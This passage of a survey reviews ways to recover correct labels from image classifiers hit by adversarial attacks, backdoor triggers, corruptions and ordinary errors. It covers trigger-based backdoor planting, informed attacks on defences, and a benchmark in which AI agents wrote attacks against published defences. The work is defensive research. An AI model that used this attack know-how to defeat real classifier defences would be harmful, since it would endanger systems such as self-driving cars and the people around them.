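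Discredited results are also still used for comparison. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) compares its defence for CLIP with several others, including those of Wu and colleagues and Alfarra and colleagues. It reports 78.5% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images for Alfarra and colleagues' method, against 1.1% for undefended CLIP. That method reinforces the predicted class, so it shouldn't be able to correct images that CLIP already mislabels. Accuracy on clean images fell from 93.4% to 89.3%, so the version in this comparison must change some labels, but the 77-point gain is probably due more to the attack than to the defence.

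### Which recovery methods have faced an informed attacker

Few recovery methods have been tested against an attacker who knew how they reach their answer. Apart from the noise test, the main ones that have are TETRA with a shortlist, Zhou and colleagues' jointly trained transition network, Wang, Liu and colleagues' classifier with two labels per class, and Xing and colleagues' counter-attack for CLIP. An attack in *ATAC* tailored to the CLIP counter-attack lowered that method's accuracy in a test on six datasets. TETRA and the transition network held up comparatively well, and both used adversarial training.

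Wang and colleagues' GAN and Ghosh and colleagues' autoencoder faced attackers who knew about the detector but did not target the recovery step.

No one seems to have tested whether attackers who know about the method can defeat Al-Afandi and Horváth's one-per-class counter-attacks, Morimoto and colleagues' single counter-attack, Kao and colleagues' blurring, Li and colleagues' PRAC, or Li, Xie and colleagues' correction network. *Detection of Iterative Adversarial Attacks via Counter Attack* gives conditions under which a counter-attack separates CW images from clean ones, but it expressly does not claim that attackers can't bypass the method.

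For some of these methods, the published results suggest what an informed attacker would do. Morimoto and colleagues' counter-attack did much worse when the attack aimed at a low-ranked class, though that attacker wasn't trying to defeat it. Recovery rates that haven't been tested against informed attackers are best read as results against attackers who don't know that a recovery step exists.

Tests are scarce partly because someone has to design a separate attack for each defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues concluded in 2020 that this work could not be automated. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that conclusion in *AutoAdvExBench* by giving AI agents the papers and code of published defences and asking for working attacks. The best agent succeeded on 21% of 51 real implementations, and an agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded on 13%. Much stronger models have appeared since,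 so testing the remaining recovery methods this way may now be practical.

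## Tests on other causes of error: backdoors, corrupted images and ordinary mistakes

The recovery methods described so far target attacks, but classifiers also make mistakes that no attacker caused. Ferreira and colleagues' survey of safety monitors describes two ways to change a classifier's answer after an attack: Al-Afandi and Horváth's counter-attacks and Li and colleagues' PRAC. Ferreira and colleagues call it an open question whether similar methods could help against other threats.

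The survey sorts the inputs that can cause dangerous errors into four groups:

- **In-distribution errors** are ordinary mistakes on images like those in the training data. The survey puts the best ImageNet classifier at close to 91% accuracy, so it still gets about one image in eleven wrong.
- **Novelty** means that the object belongs to a class the classifier doesn't know, such as a dog crossing the road when no training label covers dogs.
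- **Distributional shift** means that a known object looks different from the training examples. The cause can be a faulty sensor, fog or darkness, or something unusual in the scene itself, such as an overturned truck.
- **Adversarial inputs** are the attacked images covered so far.

Backdoors, which an attacker plants in a classifier during training, are not on the list, but they also produce wrong labels that a defender might want to correct.

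Recovery after an attack relies on up to three conditions. The true class must be among the candidates. Counter-attacks work best when the image is close to the boundary with the true class, and class maps need a wrong label that gives some information about the right one. The table gives a rough judgement of how far each condition holds for each cause of error.

| Cause of error | True class is a candidate | Image is close to the boundary | Wrong label hints at the true class |
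|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Usually | If the attack stops early | If the attack is untargeted |
| Backdoor | Yes | Unclear | Not if many classes share one wrong label |
| Corrupted image | Yes | If the corruption is mild | Hardly, if the corruption is strong |
| Unusual scene | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| Ordinary mistake | Yes | Sometimes | Often |
| Unknown object | No | – | – |

Unknown objects are the only case where naming the exact class is hopeless. Ferreira and colleagues advise handling them in a way that does not depend on finding a better prediction.

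### Backdoors

To plant a backdoor, an attacker adds a small pattern, called a trigger, to some training images and labels them all with the same target class. The trained classifier works normally on clean images but gives the target class to images that carry the trigger. For example, a car's classifier could learn to classify any stop sign with a certain sticker as a speed limit sign.

Li, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *Test-Time Detection of Backdoor Triggers for Poisoned Deep Neural Networks*, infer which class a triggered image really belongs to. They assume that another tool has already found the backdoor, identified the target class and estimated the trigger. The estimate can look quite different from the real trigger, so subtracting it from an image may leave the backdoor active. However, both patterns should activate the same neurons late in the network, and the method uses this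 similarity:

1. Add the estimated trigger to 100 clean images from each class except the target class.
2. Run these images and 100 clean images of the target class through the classifier, and record the activity of its second-to-last layer.
3. Fit a probability distribution to the recorded activity for each class.
4. When the classifier assigns a new image to the target class, compute how likely that image's activity is under each distribution.
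5. Keep the label if the target class fits best. Otherwise, flag the image and answer with the class that fits best.

The same comparison detects the trigger and recovers the true class, much as Roth and colleagues' noise test does for attacks. Li, Xiang and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with three triggers. The poisoned training images came from a single class for some classifiers and from all nine non-target classes for others.

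| Trigger | Detected, one source class | True class recovered, one source class | Detected, nine source classes | True class recovered, nine source classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chessboard pattern | 99.2% | 83.9% | 99.97% | 69.5% |
| Single pixel | 98.1% | 77.3% | 94.5% | 63.2% |
| White square | 98.5% | 86.1% | 99.9% | 89.5% |

The method raised no false alarms in these six tests. It also examines only images that the classifier assigns to the target class, so it can't change the labels of any others. With so few false alarms, it would be worth using even if triggered images were very rare.

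A label-only table like PRAC's can't match the method's accuracy when there are nine source classes. Every triggered image has the same wrong label, so the table returns the same class for all of them, which is right for 11.1% of the images if the source classes are equally common. With one source class, the table could be right every time, but the defender would have to know which class it was. If the method suggests that about 80% of the flagged images come from the same class, the defender can reasonably assume that the rest do too.

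Detecting the trigger and recovering the class worked best at different layers of the network. For the single-pixel trigger with nine source classes, switching to any of the four tested layers further from the output raised detection from 94.5% to at least 98.1%, but recovery fell from 63.2% to as low as 37%. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern for adversarial attacks, with early layers best for detection and deep layers best for identifying the class.

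An older method, Neural Cleanse, retrains the classifier on correctly labelled images that carry the estimated trigger. It recovered the true class more often in five of the six tests, with recovery rates of 81% to 94%. However, it needs a tenth of the original clean training set, and those results are for the best learning rate tried. For the white square with nine source classes, recovery ranged from 60% to 81% across the four lowest learning rates.

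On other data, the newer method recovered the true class for 94% to 98% of triggered MNIST digits, but only 55% to 72% of triggered images from a dataset of 20 people's faces. It also flagged 14.3% of the clean face images, but that test had at most 15 images, so two false alarms would explain the figure.

All these rates assume that the first tool identified the target class correctly and that the attacker doesn't know about the defence. An attacker who did know could try to make triggered images produce the same late-layer activity as clean images of the target class.

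### Why excluding the predicted class is risky for corrupted images

A classifier often still labels an image correctly after fog, blur or sensor noise corrupts it, because these corruptions aren't designed to cause a wrong label. Tsai, Mao and Yang (2023), in *Convolutional Visual Prompt for Robust Visual Perception*, tested an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption to CIFAR-10 images at five strengths. The classifier labelled 41.76% of the images correctly.

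If a detector flags every corrupted image and the system excludes the predicted class, every correct prediction becomes wrong. The recovery step would then have to name the true class of more than 71.7% of the misclassified images (41.76/58.24) to improve overall accuracy. Ferreira and colleagues point out that unusual inputs can be safe and familiar ones dangerous. Class exclusion therefore needs a detector that recognises wrong predictions, not just unusual images.

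Wrong labels become less informative as the corruption gets stronger. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) tested people and three ImageNet networks on distorted photographs from 16 equally common classes. As the distortion increased, people continued to use all 16 answers about equally often, while the networks' answers became concentrated in a few classes. Under strong noise, ResNet-152 labelled almost every image "bottle", and a label-only table would then be right for about one image in 16.

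The favoured answers also changed with the distortion. When Geirhos and colleagues disturbed the phases of an image's frequency components instead of adding noise, ResNet-152 favoured "dog" and "bird". A wrong label may therefore be better evidence of the kind of distortion than of the object. That could help a defender choose a correction, but a table built for noisy images would be of little use for other distortions.

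In an earlier version of the study, *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017), noise that reduced people's accuracy from 80.5% to 75.1% reduced VGG-16's from 89.9% to 44.0%. At six times that noise level, AlexNet and GoogLeNet answered "bottle" for nearly every image. These are old networks, and newer ones may cope with much more noise before they start giving the same answer for nearly every image.

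Training on distorted images solves the problem only for the distortions in the training set. Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on eight kinds of image, leaving out either uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount, or salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. Accuracy on the omitted noise was only 11% to 14%, compared with more than 70% for a network trained on it and 6.25% for guessing. A network trained to correct class scores could well have the same weakness, since Li, Xie and colleagues' network often failed on attacks that weren't in its training set.

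### Reversing damage without using labels

A correction that doesn't depend on the predicted class avoids both problems. Mao, Chiquier and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks are Reversible with Natural Supervision*, take this approach with the image repair that Croce and colleagues re-examined. Its extra network takes the classifier's late-layer features and learns to recognise when two cropped or recoloured copies come from the same picture. For a pair of copies *i* and *j* of one picture, its loss is

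−ln [exp(cos(*z*ᵢ, *z*ⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(cos(*z*ᵢ, *z*ₖ)/τ)],

where *z* stands for the features of a copy, cos measures how similar two sets of features are, τ is a constant, and the sum includes copies of other pictures. The loss is low when copies of the same picture have similar features and copies of different pictures don't. None of this requires knowing what a picture shows.

Attacks on the classifier also raised this loss, although the attacker wasn't trying to. The defence therefore searches for a small change to the image that lowers the loss. It takes 40 gradient steps and can change each pixel by up to twice the attack's limit. The classifier then labels the repaired image. The defence uses no detector and excludes no class, so a clean image can keep its correct label, but Mao and colleagues found that larger repairs often reduced accuracy on clean images.

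The gains were modest. Under PGD, the method raised the accuracy of six adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers by 0.5 to 2.3 percentage points. The reported gains under AutoAttack were larger, at 6.6 to 9.3 points, but less reliable because AutoAttack's output includes clean images. When Croce and colleagues attacked only the underlying classifier, they measured 63.9% accuracy with the repair and 59.4% without it, but the repair slightly lowered accuracy when they attacked the whole system.

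The repair barely helped with natural corruption, even though this looks like a good use for the method because nobody is trying to get around it. Tsai and colleagues, whose team included Mao, did confirm that corruption also raises the loss, and that stronger corruption raises it more. The table compares the repair's error rates with those of their own method, which filters the image instead of changing each pixel separately. ImageNet-R contains artistic renditions of objects, and ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that ResNet-50 always gets wrong.

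| Test set | No repair | Pixel-by-pixel repair | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 58.24% | 57.94% | 52.37% |
| ImageNet-R | 63.83% | 68.86% | 63.06% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 75.90% | 75.93% | 75.30% |
| ImageNet-A | 100.0% | 99.94% | 98.4% |

The likely reason is that a pixel-by-pixel repair can lower the loss in many ways that don't make the object easier to recognise. In one test with noisy images, Tsai and colleagues removed the limit on the repair's size and ran more steps. The loss fell a lot, but accuracy did not improve.

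Their filter computes each change from the surrounding pixels, using the same rule across the whole image. It has less than 1% as many parameters, and it suits corruptions such as blur, which follow a similar rule everywhere. It helped much less with renditions and sketches, where the object itself looks different and there is no damage to undo.

On CIFAR-10-C, changing the classifier worked far better than repairing the image. The classifier normally rescales its internal values using averages from the training data. Recomputing those averages from each batch of 16 corrupted images cut the error to 38.51%, and adding the filter cut it to 37.39%. But the same adjustment raised the error on ImageNet-R from 63.83% to 67.29%, so it doesn't always help either.

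Lin and Lee (2025), in *Monitor and Recover*, argue that systems that act in the physical world should try to recover from distributional shift, because abstaining is a poor option when no person can take over. They train an agent to choose a sequence of standard operations, such as removing noise or evening out brightness, that makes the incoming images more like the training data. They report that this partly restores accuracy on corrupted images. Like Tsai and colleagues' filter, the method addresses the cause of the error and leaves the choice of class to the original classifier.

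### Ordinary mistakes

An ordinary mistake has no trigger or corruption to remove, but the network's earlier layers may have indicated the right class. *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues, 2021) presents SelfChecker, a tool based on an earlier finding that a network's last layers sometimes turn a correct internal prediction into a wrong one. In the paper's example, a network labels a handwritten 6 as a 1, although two of its three convolutional layers respond to the image as they would to a 6.

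SelfChecker first records how each layer responds to training images of each class. For a new image, it finds the class that each layer's response fits best. It uses a separate set of labelled images to choose which layers to check for each predicted class. If the responses of at least half of those layers best fit a class other than the predicted one, SelfChecker raises a provisional alarm and scores every class as a possible replacement.

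A class's score is the share of layers that favour it, multiplied by a weight learned from earlier mistakes. In this invented example, the classifier has predicted "speed limit". Of 100 earlier alarms for that prediction, 20 were false and the other 80 were raised by images of stop or yield signs.

| | Stop | Yield | Speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of earlier cases | 60/80 | 20/80 | 20/100 |
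| Accuracy of the consulted layers in those cases | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Weight | 0.675 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| Share of layers favouring the class now | 2/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Score | 0.338 | 0.050 | 0.025 |

SelfChecker raises the alarm and suggests "stop". The weights are a class map, since they record which true classes are mistaken for each predicted class. Unlike with PRAC's table, the current image also affects the answer. The predicted class remains a candidate, and if it gets the highest score, SelfChecker cancels the alarm. This probably helps explain the low false-alarm rate.

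Across ten combinations of dataset and network, SelfChecker flagged an average of 60.56% of wrong predictions and 2.04% of correct ones. As with class exclusion, acting on a false alarm always turns a correct answer into a wrong one. The published rates can be used to work out how accurate the suggestions must be for the system to raise overall accuracy. Each row of the table covers 10,000 test images.

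| Dataset and network | Mistakes | Mistakes flagged | Correct answers flagged | Suggestions that must be right to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ConvNet | 64 | 40 | 23 | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 792 | 413 | 59 | 14% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 3,321 | 2,797 | 439 | 16% |

The last column gives the share of flagged mistakes for which the suggested class must be correct to break even. This share is highest for the most accurate classifier, because it makes so few mistakes that false alarms matter more. On CIFAR-10, even guessing randomly among the other nine classes would nearly break even, and perfect suggestions would raise accuracy by 3.5 points.

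Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues report that the suggestions improve accuracy on ten-class datasets. They make no such general claim for CIFAR-100, although SelfChecker detected mistakes best there, flagging more than 80% of them. They also note that a good suggestion is harder to produce than a good alarm, because the layers have to agree on the right class, not just disagree with the prediction.

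Counter-attacks may be less suitable for ordinary mistakes. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, 75% of the wrong predictions had a probability above 70%, which left less than 30% for any other class. By contrast, an attack that stops just past the decision boundary leaves the top two classes almost tied. Morimoto and colleagues' single counter-attack depended heavily on images that had only just changed class, although probability is not the same as distance from the boundary.

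SelfChecker also raised alarms for two self-driving networks, which output a steering angle. It caught 99.0% of the abnormal outputs from one network and 93.4% of those from the other, with false-alarm rates of 9.4% and 4.6%. Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues could not test corrected steering because each case in the data was labelled only as normal or abnormal.

### Replacing the image with a similar training image

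SelfChecker relies on new images resembling the training data. Several members of the same team dropped that requirement in a second tool, InputReflector, which is designed to map an unfamiliar image to a familiar one (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2021, *Generalizing Neural Networks by Reflecting Deviating Data in Production*).

InputReflector adds two networks that turn images into lists of numbers, which it compares to measure how similar two images are. The first network learns from normal, blurred and extremely blurred training images. If a new image is very close to some training image, the original classifier labels it. If it is too far from all of them, the system raises an alarm and gives no label. Images in between go to the second network, which finds the most similar training image and returns that image's label.

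Xiao, Sun and colleagues blurred, brightened or zoomed each test image, or reduced its contrast, until the classifier got it wrong. They then mixed the altered images with the originals. The table gives the accuracy of VGG-16 on two of the CIFAR-10 mixtures. In the "extra training" column, the classifier had also been trained on blurred images.

| Alteration | Classifier alone | SelfChecker | Extra training | InputReflector |
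|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 46.85% | 44.39% | 88.59% | 88.42% |
| Brightness | 45.33% | 48.45% | 70.99% | 77.43% |

SelfChecker was almost useless here, which is direct evidence that a correction designed for ordinary mistakes can fail on altered images. InputReflector did well on brightened images even though it had learned only from blurred ones. It raised accuracy from 50.08% to 84.63%, averaged over all datasets, networks and alterations.

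The extra training reached 84.02% on average, so it provided most of the benefit without any recovery step. InputReflector's main advantages are that it leaves the original classifier unchanged and can reject images that are too unfamiliar to label.

With a threshold that catches 95% of altered images, InputReflector's first network would also flag about 43% of normal ones. These false alarms do fairly little harm, because the method doesn't exclude the classifier's answer and the images can still get the right label. The search also avoids the flaw in Thakur and colleagues' nearest-neighbour test, because it takes its reference images from the training set and doesn't include the unaltered originals.

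Each altered image is blurred or brightened only enough to fool the classifier, much like an attack that stops as soon as the label changes. This makes the images relatively easy cases, and heavier blur could give much worse results. It also makes them a promising test for single counter-attacks.

Xiao, Sun and colleagues added attacked images to the training data in one experiment. This harmed InputReflector less than it harmed the retrained classifier. They did not measure how well InputReflector corrects attacked images, so the results don't show whether one tool could handle both attacks and natural changes.

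### Comparing the same method on several threats

Of the corrections in this section, only Mao and colleagues' repair has results for both attacks and natural corruption. Its gain was 4.5 points against an attacker who ignored it and 0.3 points on CIFAR-10-C. The comparison is only rough because the two gains were measured on different classifiers, and the attacked one had been adversarially trained.

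Studies of detectors already use a better design. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, tested each of 24 monitors on nine sets of difficult images, using the same classifiers throughout. Three sets contained unknown classes, three contained brightened, pixelated or blurred images, and three contained FGSM, PGD or DeepFool attacks. A recovery study could use the six sets with known classes in the same way, and count how many wrong labels each method corrects and how many correct labels it makes wrong.

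Dang and colleagues chose detector thresholds by maximising the F1-score, a standard measure that combines missed errors and false alarms. In 116 of 864 experiments, the resulting threshold rejected every image in the test, which is the worst case for a system that excludes the predicted class.

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, give three measures of a monitor's overall effect. Safety gain is the system's average safety with the monitor minus its average without it. The other two measure the remaining danger and the useful work lost to unnecessary alarms. The safety scores can depend on the situation, so that misreading a stop sign counts for more than confusing two speed limits.

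Their basic classification example counts every flagged image as safe, because the system stops relying on the label. This simplification would need to change for recovery methods, because they give the system a new label to act on, and that label may be wrong. If SelfChecker's suggestions on CIFAR-10 were right for half of the 413 mistakes it flagged on ResNet-20, it would correct about 206 labels and replace 59 correct labels with wrong ones, a net gain of 1.5 percentage points. Counting all 413 as safe would suggest a gain of 4.1 points.

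## Answering with a broader category when the exact class cannot be recovered

Ferreira and colleagues suggest that a recovery system that can't decide between "car" and "truck" could answer "vehicle", which is right either way. If it had to name one class, it could wrongly pick "car" for a truck, even after correctly narrowing the answer down to those two. Their idea, which they did not test in an experiment, would extend Classification Failure Mode Effects Analysis (CFMEA), a method by Rick Salay and colleagues for finding out which of a classifier's errors are dangerous.

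### Ranking errors by the harm they lead to

CFMEA adapts an older engineering technique, failure mode and effects analysis. As *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020) describes the older technique, engineers list the ways a system can fail, establish the causes and effects of each failure, rank the failures by risk, and deal with the riskiest. Risk combines how likely a failure is with how severe its consequences are.

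When a classifier confuses two classes, the severity depends on what the system does next. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of an emergency braking system that should stop for a pedestrian but only slow down slightly for a moving vehicle. Mistaking a tree for a street lamp might not change the car's behaviour at all. In this invented ranking, risk is the share of images multiplied by a severity from 0 to 100:

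| Error | Share of images | Severity | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian labelled as a vehicle | 0.1% | 100 | 0.10 |
| Car labelled as a truck | 4% | 1 | 0.04 |
| Tree labelled as a street lamp | 10% | 0 | 0 |

Without an attack, the most frequent error is the least important one. An attacker changes this by choosing which error to cause, so the usual frequencies are a poor guide to which errors will occur, and severity matters most.

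A designer could use such a ranking to decide which classes to group together. "Vehicle" is a useful answer if the self-driving car should respond the same way to every kind of vehicle. Czarnecki formalizes this condition in *Uncertainty-Centric Safety Assurance of ML-Based Perception for Automated Driving*, a set of slides on related work with Salay. An action is safe for a broad category only if it is safe for everything the category covers.

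Czarnecki gives the example of a small tree of classes for the lane ahead, which is either clear or obstructed. An obstruction is either a static object or another vehicle. He sets an error level of one in a billion, to be met at all times, for telling a clear lane from an obstructed one. For telling a static object from a vehicle, he accepts an error level of one in ten thousand, to be met only 90% of the time. Presumably this is enough because a car can stop for an obstruction without identifying it.

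Road signs are a harder case. Answering "traffic sign" for a tampered stop sign would do little good, because the category also covers speed limit signs and there may be no single action that is safe for both. "Stop or yield" would be a better category, since both signs require the car to slow down.

### Adding up probabilities in a tree

Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2024), in *Hierarchical Selective Classification*, use a simple rule that works with any trained classifier:

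1. Arrange the classes in a tree, with the exact classes as its leaves and a category that covers everything at the root.
2. Give each broader category the sum of the probabilities of its leaves.
3. Start at the most probable leaf and climb until the probability reaches a threshold.

Before adding up the probabilities of exact classes to get those of broader categories, the method divides all the class scores by a constant, chosen to make the probabilities match how often the classifier is right. Without this step, small errors in the exact-class probabilities could add up in the broader categories.

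Suppose a classifier gives an unattacked image probabilities of 46% for "car", 41% for "truck", 8% for "bus", 3% for "dog" and 2% for "deer", and the threshold is 80%. "Car" is below the threshold, so the rule moves up to "vehicle", which totals 95%, and stops there. With a threshold of 97%, it would move up to the root and answer "anything", which amounts to a refusal. Raising the threshold can never make a correct answer wrong, because each broader category includes all the classes below it.

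### What an attack does to the sums

The rule is designed for an uncertain classifier, but many attacks produce a confident one. The next table shows three invented attacks on an image of a truck, again with a threshold of 80%. Each cell gives the probability before and after the system excludes the adversarial class and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 100%.

| | Attack towards "car" | Attack towards "dog" | Attack towards "dog" that also raises "deer" |
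|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 96%, excluded | 1%, 20% | 0.4%, 4% |
| Truck | 3%, 75% | 3%, 60% | 1%, 10% |
| Bus | 0.4%, 10% | 0.5%, 10% | 0.1%, 1% |
| Dog | 0.4%, 10% | 95%, excluded | 90%, excluded |
| Deer | 0.2%, 5% | 0.5%, 10% | 8.5%, 85% |
| All vehicles | 99.4%, 85% | 4.5%, 90% | 1.5%, 15% |
| All animals | 0.6%, 15% | 95.5%, 10% | 98.5%, 85% |
| Answer | "car", "vehicle" | "dog", "vehicle" | "dog", "deer" |

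Without the exclusion, all three answers are wrong because the adversarial class passes the threshold by itself. A higher threshold would correct the first answer by changing "car" to "vehicle". For the other two, it would at first only change "dog" to "animal", which is still wrong for a truck.

Excluding the adversarial class corrects the first two answers. Let *p* be the probability of that class and *P*(*v*) the probability of a category *v*. Exclusion changes the probability of a category that contained the adversarial class to (*P*(*v*) − *p*)/(1 − *p*), and that of any other category to *P*(*v*)/(1 − *p*). The first is at most *P*(*v*) and the second is at least *P*(*v*), so exclusion shifts probability away from the branch the attack moved the image into. This helps if the attack moved the image into a distant branch, but if the image stayed within the true branch, as in the first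 column, exclusion makes the correct category less probable.

In the last column, exclusion isn't enough because the attack also raised the score of a related class. This could easily happen in practice, since a change that makes a truck look more like a dog to the classifier may also make it look more like other animals.

Broad answers also make false alarms less harmful. If the detector mistakenly flags a clean photograph of a car, excluding "car" rules out the exact answer, but the system can still correctly answer "vehicle". This fails only if a wrong class or category passes the threshold after the exclusion.

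An even simpler rule would label every flagged image with the category directly above its adversarial class. This label is correct for every correctly classified image that was flagged by mistake, and for every attack that changes the prediction to another class in the same category. On ImageNet, "canine" would have been correct for most of the attacked canine images in Ozbulak and colleagues' tests.

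Answering with a broader category would work best on classifiers trained to resist attacks. *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models* (2021) attacked CIFAR-10 images with 20 steps of PGD, changing each pixel by up to 8/255. On a robust ResNet-18, attacks that had to turn a vehicle into an animal could have a success rate of almost zero. An ordinary ResNet-18 separated vehicles from animals less clearly.

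Answering with the broader category of the predicted class loses its advantage when the attacker picks the target class at random. CIFAR-10 has four vehicle classes and six animal classes, so a randomly chosen wrong class is in the same group as the true class only 47% of the time. Always answering "animal" would be right 60% of the time.

An attacker who knows that the system can answer with a broader category would aim for a label outside the image's true category. *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* calls the result a "hierarchical adversarial example", an attacked image whose wrong label belongs to a different coarse class from the true one.

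### How much precision accuracy costs

The idea of trading precision for accuracy in large-scale image recognition goes back to Deng, Krause and colleagues (2012), in *Hedging Your Bets*. They count an answer as correct if it is the true class or any category above it. Always answering "entity", the root of their tree, would then be 100% accurate and useless, so they also reward precision. The reward *r*ᵥ for a correct answer *v* is log₂(number of classes / number of classes under *v*), which measures how much the answer narrows down the possibilities. Their method, DARTS, picks the category with the highest value of

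(*r*ᵥ + λ) · *P*(*v*),

and searches for the λ that gives the required accuracy. In the example of the unattacked image, "car" has a reward of 2.32, "vehicle" 0.74 and the root 0. With λ = 0, "car" wins by 1.07 to 0.70. With λ = 1, "vehicle" wins by 1.65 to 1.53, and with λ = 20 the root wins.

Deng and colleagues' ordinary classifier correctly identified 41.5% of images from 1,000 ImageNet classes. When they required 90% accuracy, DARTS gave an exact class for 28% of the images, a broader category for 55%, and only "entity" for 17%. With 7,404 classes, the shares were 19%, 64% and 17%. A weak classifier could therefore reach 90% accuracy and still give an informative answer for most images.

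Modern classifiers lose less precision. Goren and colleagues tested their climbing rule on 1,115 ImageNet classifiers. They define precision as 1 − log(number of classes under the answer)/log(total number of classes), which is 0 for the root of the hierarchy and 1 for an exact class. With 1,000 classes, a category of ten scores 0.67 and a category of 100 scores 0.33. For one large vision transformer, a threshold of 0.77 cut the error rate from 13% to 4%, with an average precision of 0.8.

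To choose the threshold, Goren and colleagues take a set of labelled calibration images and find, for each one, the lowest threshold at which the answer would have been correct. They sort these values and take the one that about 95% of the images don't exceed, if 95% is the target. With 5,000 images, this is the 4,751st value. The table shows the average precision across all the classifiers:

| Target accuracy | Climbing rule | DARTS |
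|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| 95% | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| 99% | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| 99.5% | 0.26 | 0.13 |

The last few points of accuracy reduce precision by far the most. A precision of 0.76 corresponds to a category of about five classes, and 0.40 to one of about 63. This is a problem for safety-critical systems, which need very high accuracy and so may get answers too vague to act on.

Neither study tested attacked images. Deng and colleagues' work predates the first published attacks on deep image classifiers. Goren and colleagues included eight adversarially trained classifiers in their comparison of training methods, but tested them on the ordinary validation photographs. Their accuracy guarantee also holds only if the calibration images and the new image are exchangeable, meaning that they come from the same source and their order carries no information, and an attack breaks this assumption.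 A defender could calibrate the threshold on attacked images after excluding the adversarial class, but the guarantee would then cover only the same mix of attacks.

### Objects the model never learned

A broad answer is also useful when the object belongs to none of the classifier's classes, like the dog on the road in Ferreira and colleagues' example. Every exact answer is then wrong, so a method that excludes the predicted class and must choose among the rest only replaces one wrong answer with another. The correct response is either a broader category, such as "animal", or a refusal.

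Deng and colleagues tested DARTS on unfamiliar classes by removing five randomly chosen classes (three dog breeds, ambulances and racing cars) from a set of 57, both from the training images and from the tree. An ordinary classifier necessarily scores 0% on these classes. DARTS gave a correct broader category for a significant share of the images. The test was fairly easy because other dogs and vehicles remained in the tree. If an object has no related classes in the tree, the only correct answer is the root.

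Excluding the predicted class can prevent the system from giving a correct broader answer. Suppose a classifier that was never trained on dogs is shown one and assigns probabilities of 50% to "cat", 20% to "horse", 15% to "deer" and 15% to "car". "Animal" has a total of 85%, which passes a threshold of 80%. If a detector flags the image and the system excludes "cat", "animal" has only 70% of the remaining probability, and the system refuses to answer. The refusal is still correct, but a self-driving car relying on the system would lose the information that there is an animal on the road.

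The threshold can also fail on objects outside the training classes. The softmax divides 100% of the probability among the known classes whatever the image shows, so a classifier can assign one of them a very high probability even when the object belongs to none of them. Deng and colleagues' accuracy guarantee covers only the training classes.

### Answering with a set of classes

Conformal prediction gives a set of classes, such as "car or truck", which doesn't have to match a category in any tree of categories. The defender uses labelled calibration images to set a cutoff for the class scores, and the set contains every class that passes it. If new images are exchangeable with the calibration images, the set contains the true class with at least a chosen probability, such as 90%, averaged over images. *Hierarchical Conformal Classification* (2025) combines this with a tree, so a set can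 include broader categories alongside exact classes and keep the guarantee.

An attack breaks this guarantee too. On Places365, the five highest-scoring classes from Li and colleagues' ResNet-50 included the true class for about 85% of clean photographs, but for less than 10% after either targeted attack. To restore the guarantee, the defender needs a limit *M* on how far an attack of the permitted size can move any class's score. If the defender lowers the cutoff by *M*, the attacked image's set contains every class in the clean image's set, so it is at least as likely to include the true class.

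Lowering the cutoff to allow for an attack makes the sets larger. If the cutoff is a probability of 10% and an attack can shift any probability by up to 8 points, the new cutoff is 2%. If the attack can shift them by 10 points or more, the set contains every class. On an ordinary network, a strong attack can lower the true class's probability from nearly 100% to almost zero, so the guaranteed set would be useless. Robust classifiers allow a smaller *M*, but their sets can still be large. On one ImageNet classifier, the top twenty classes included the true one for only about 60% of Blau and colleagues' attacked images. To include it for 90%, a system that adds classes in order of probability would need more than twenty classes for at least 30% of the images.

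Removing the adversarial class shrinks each set that contains it by one class but also weakens the guarantee. If the removed class is the true one for 5% of the images, a 90% guarantee falls to 85%.
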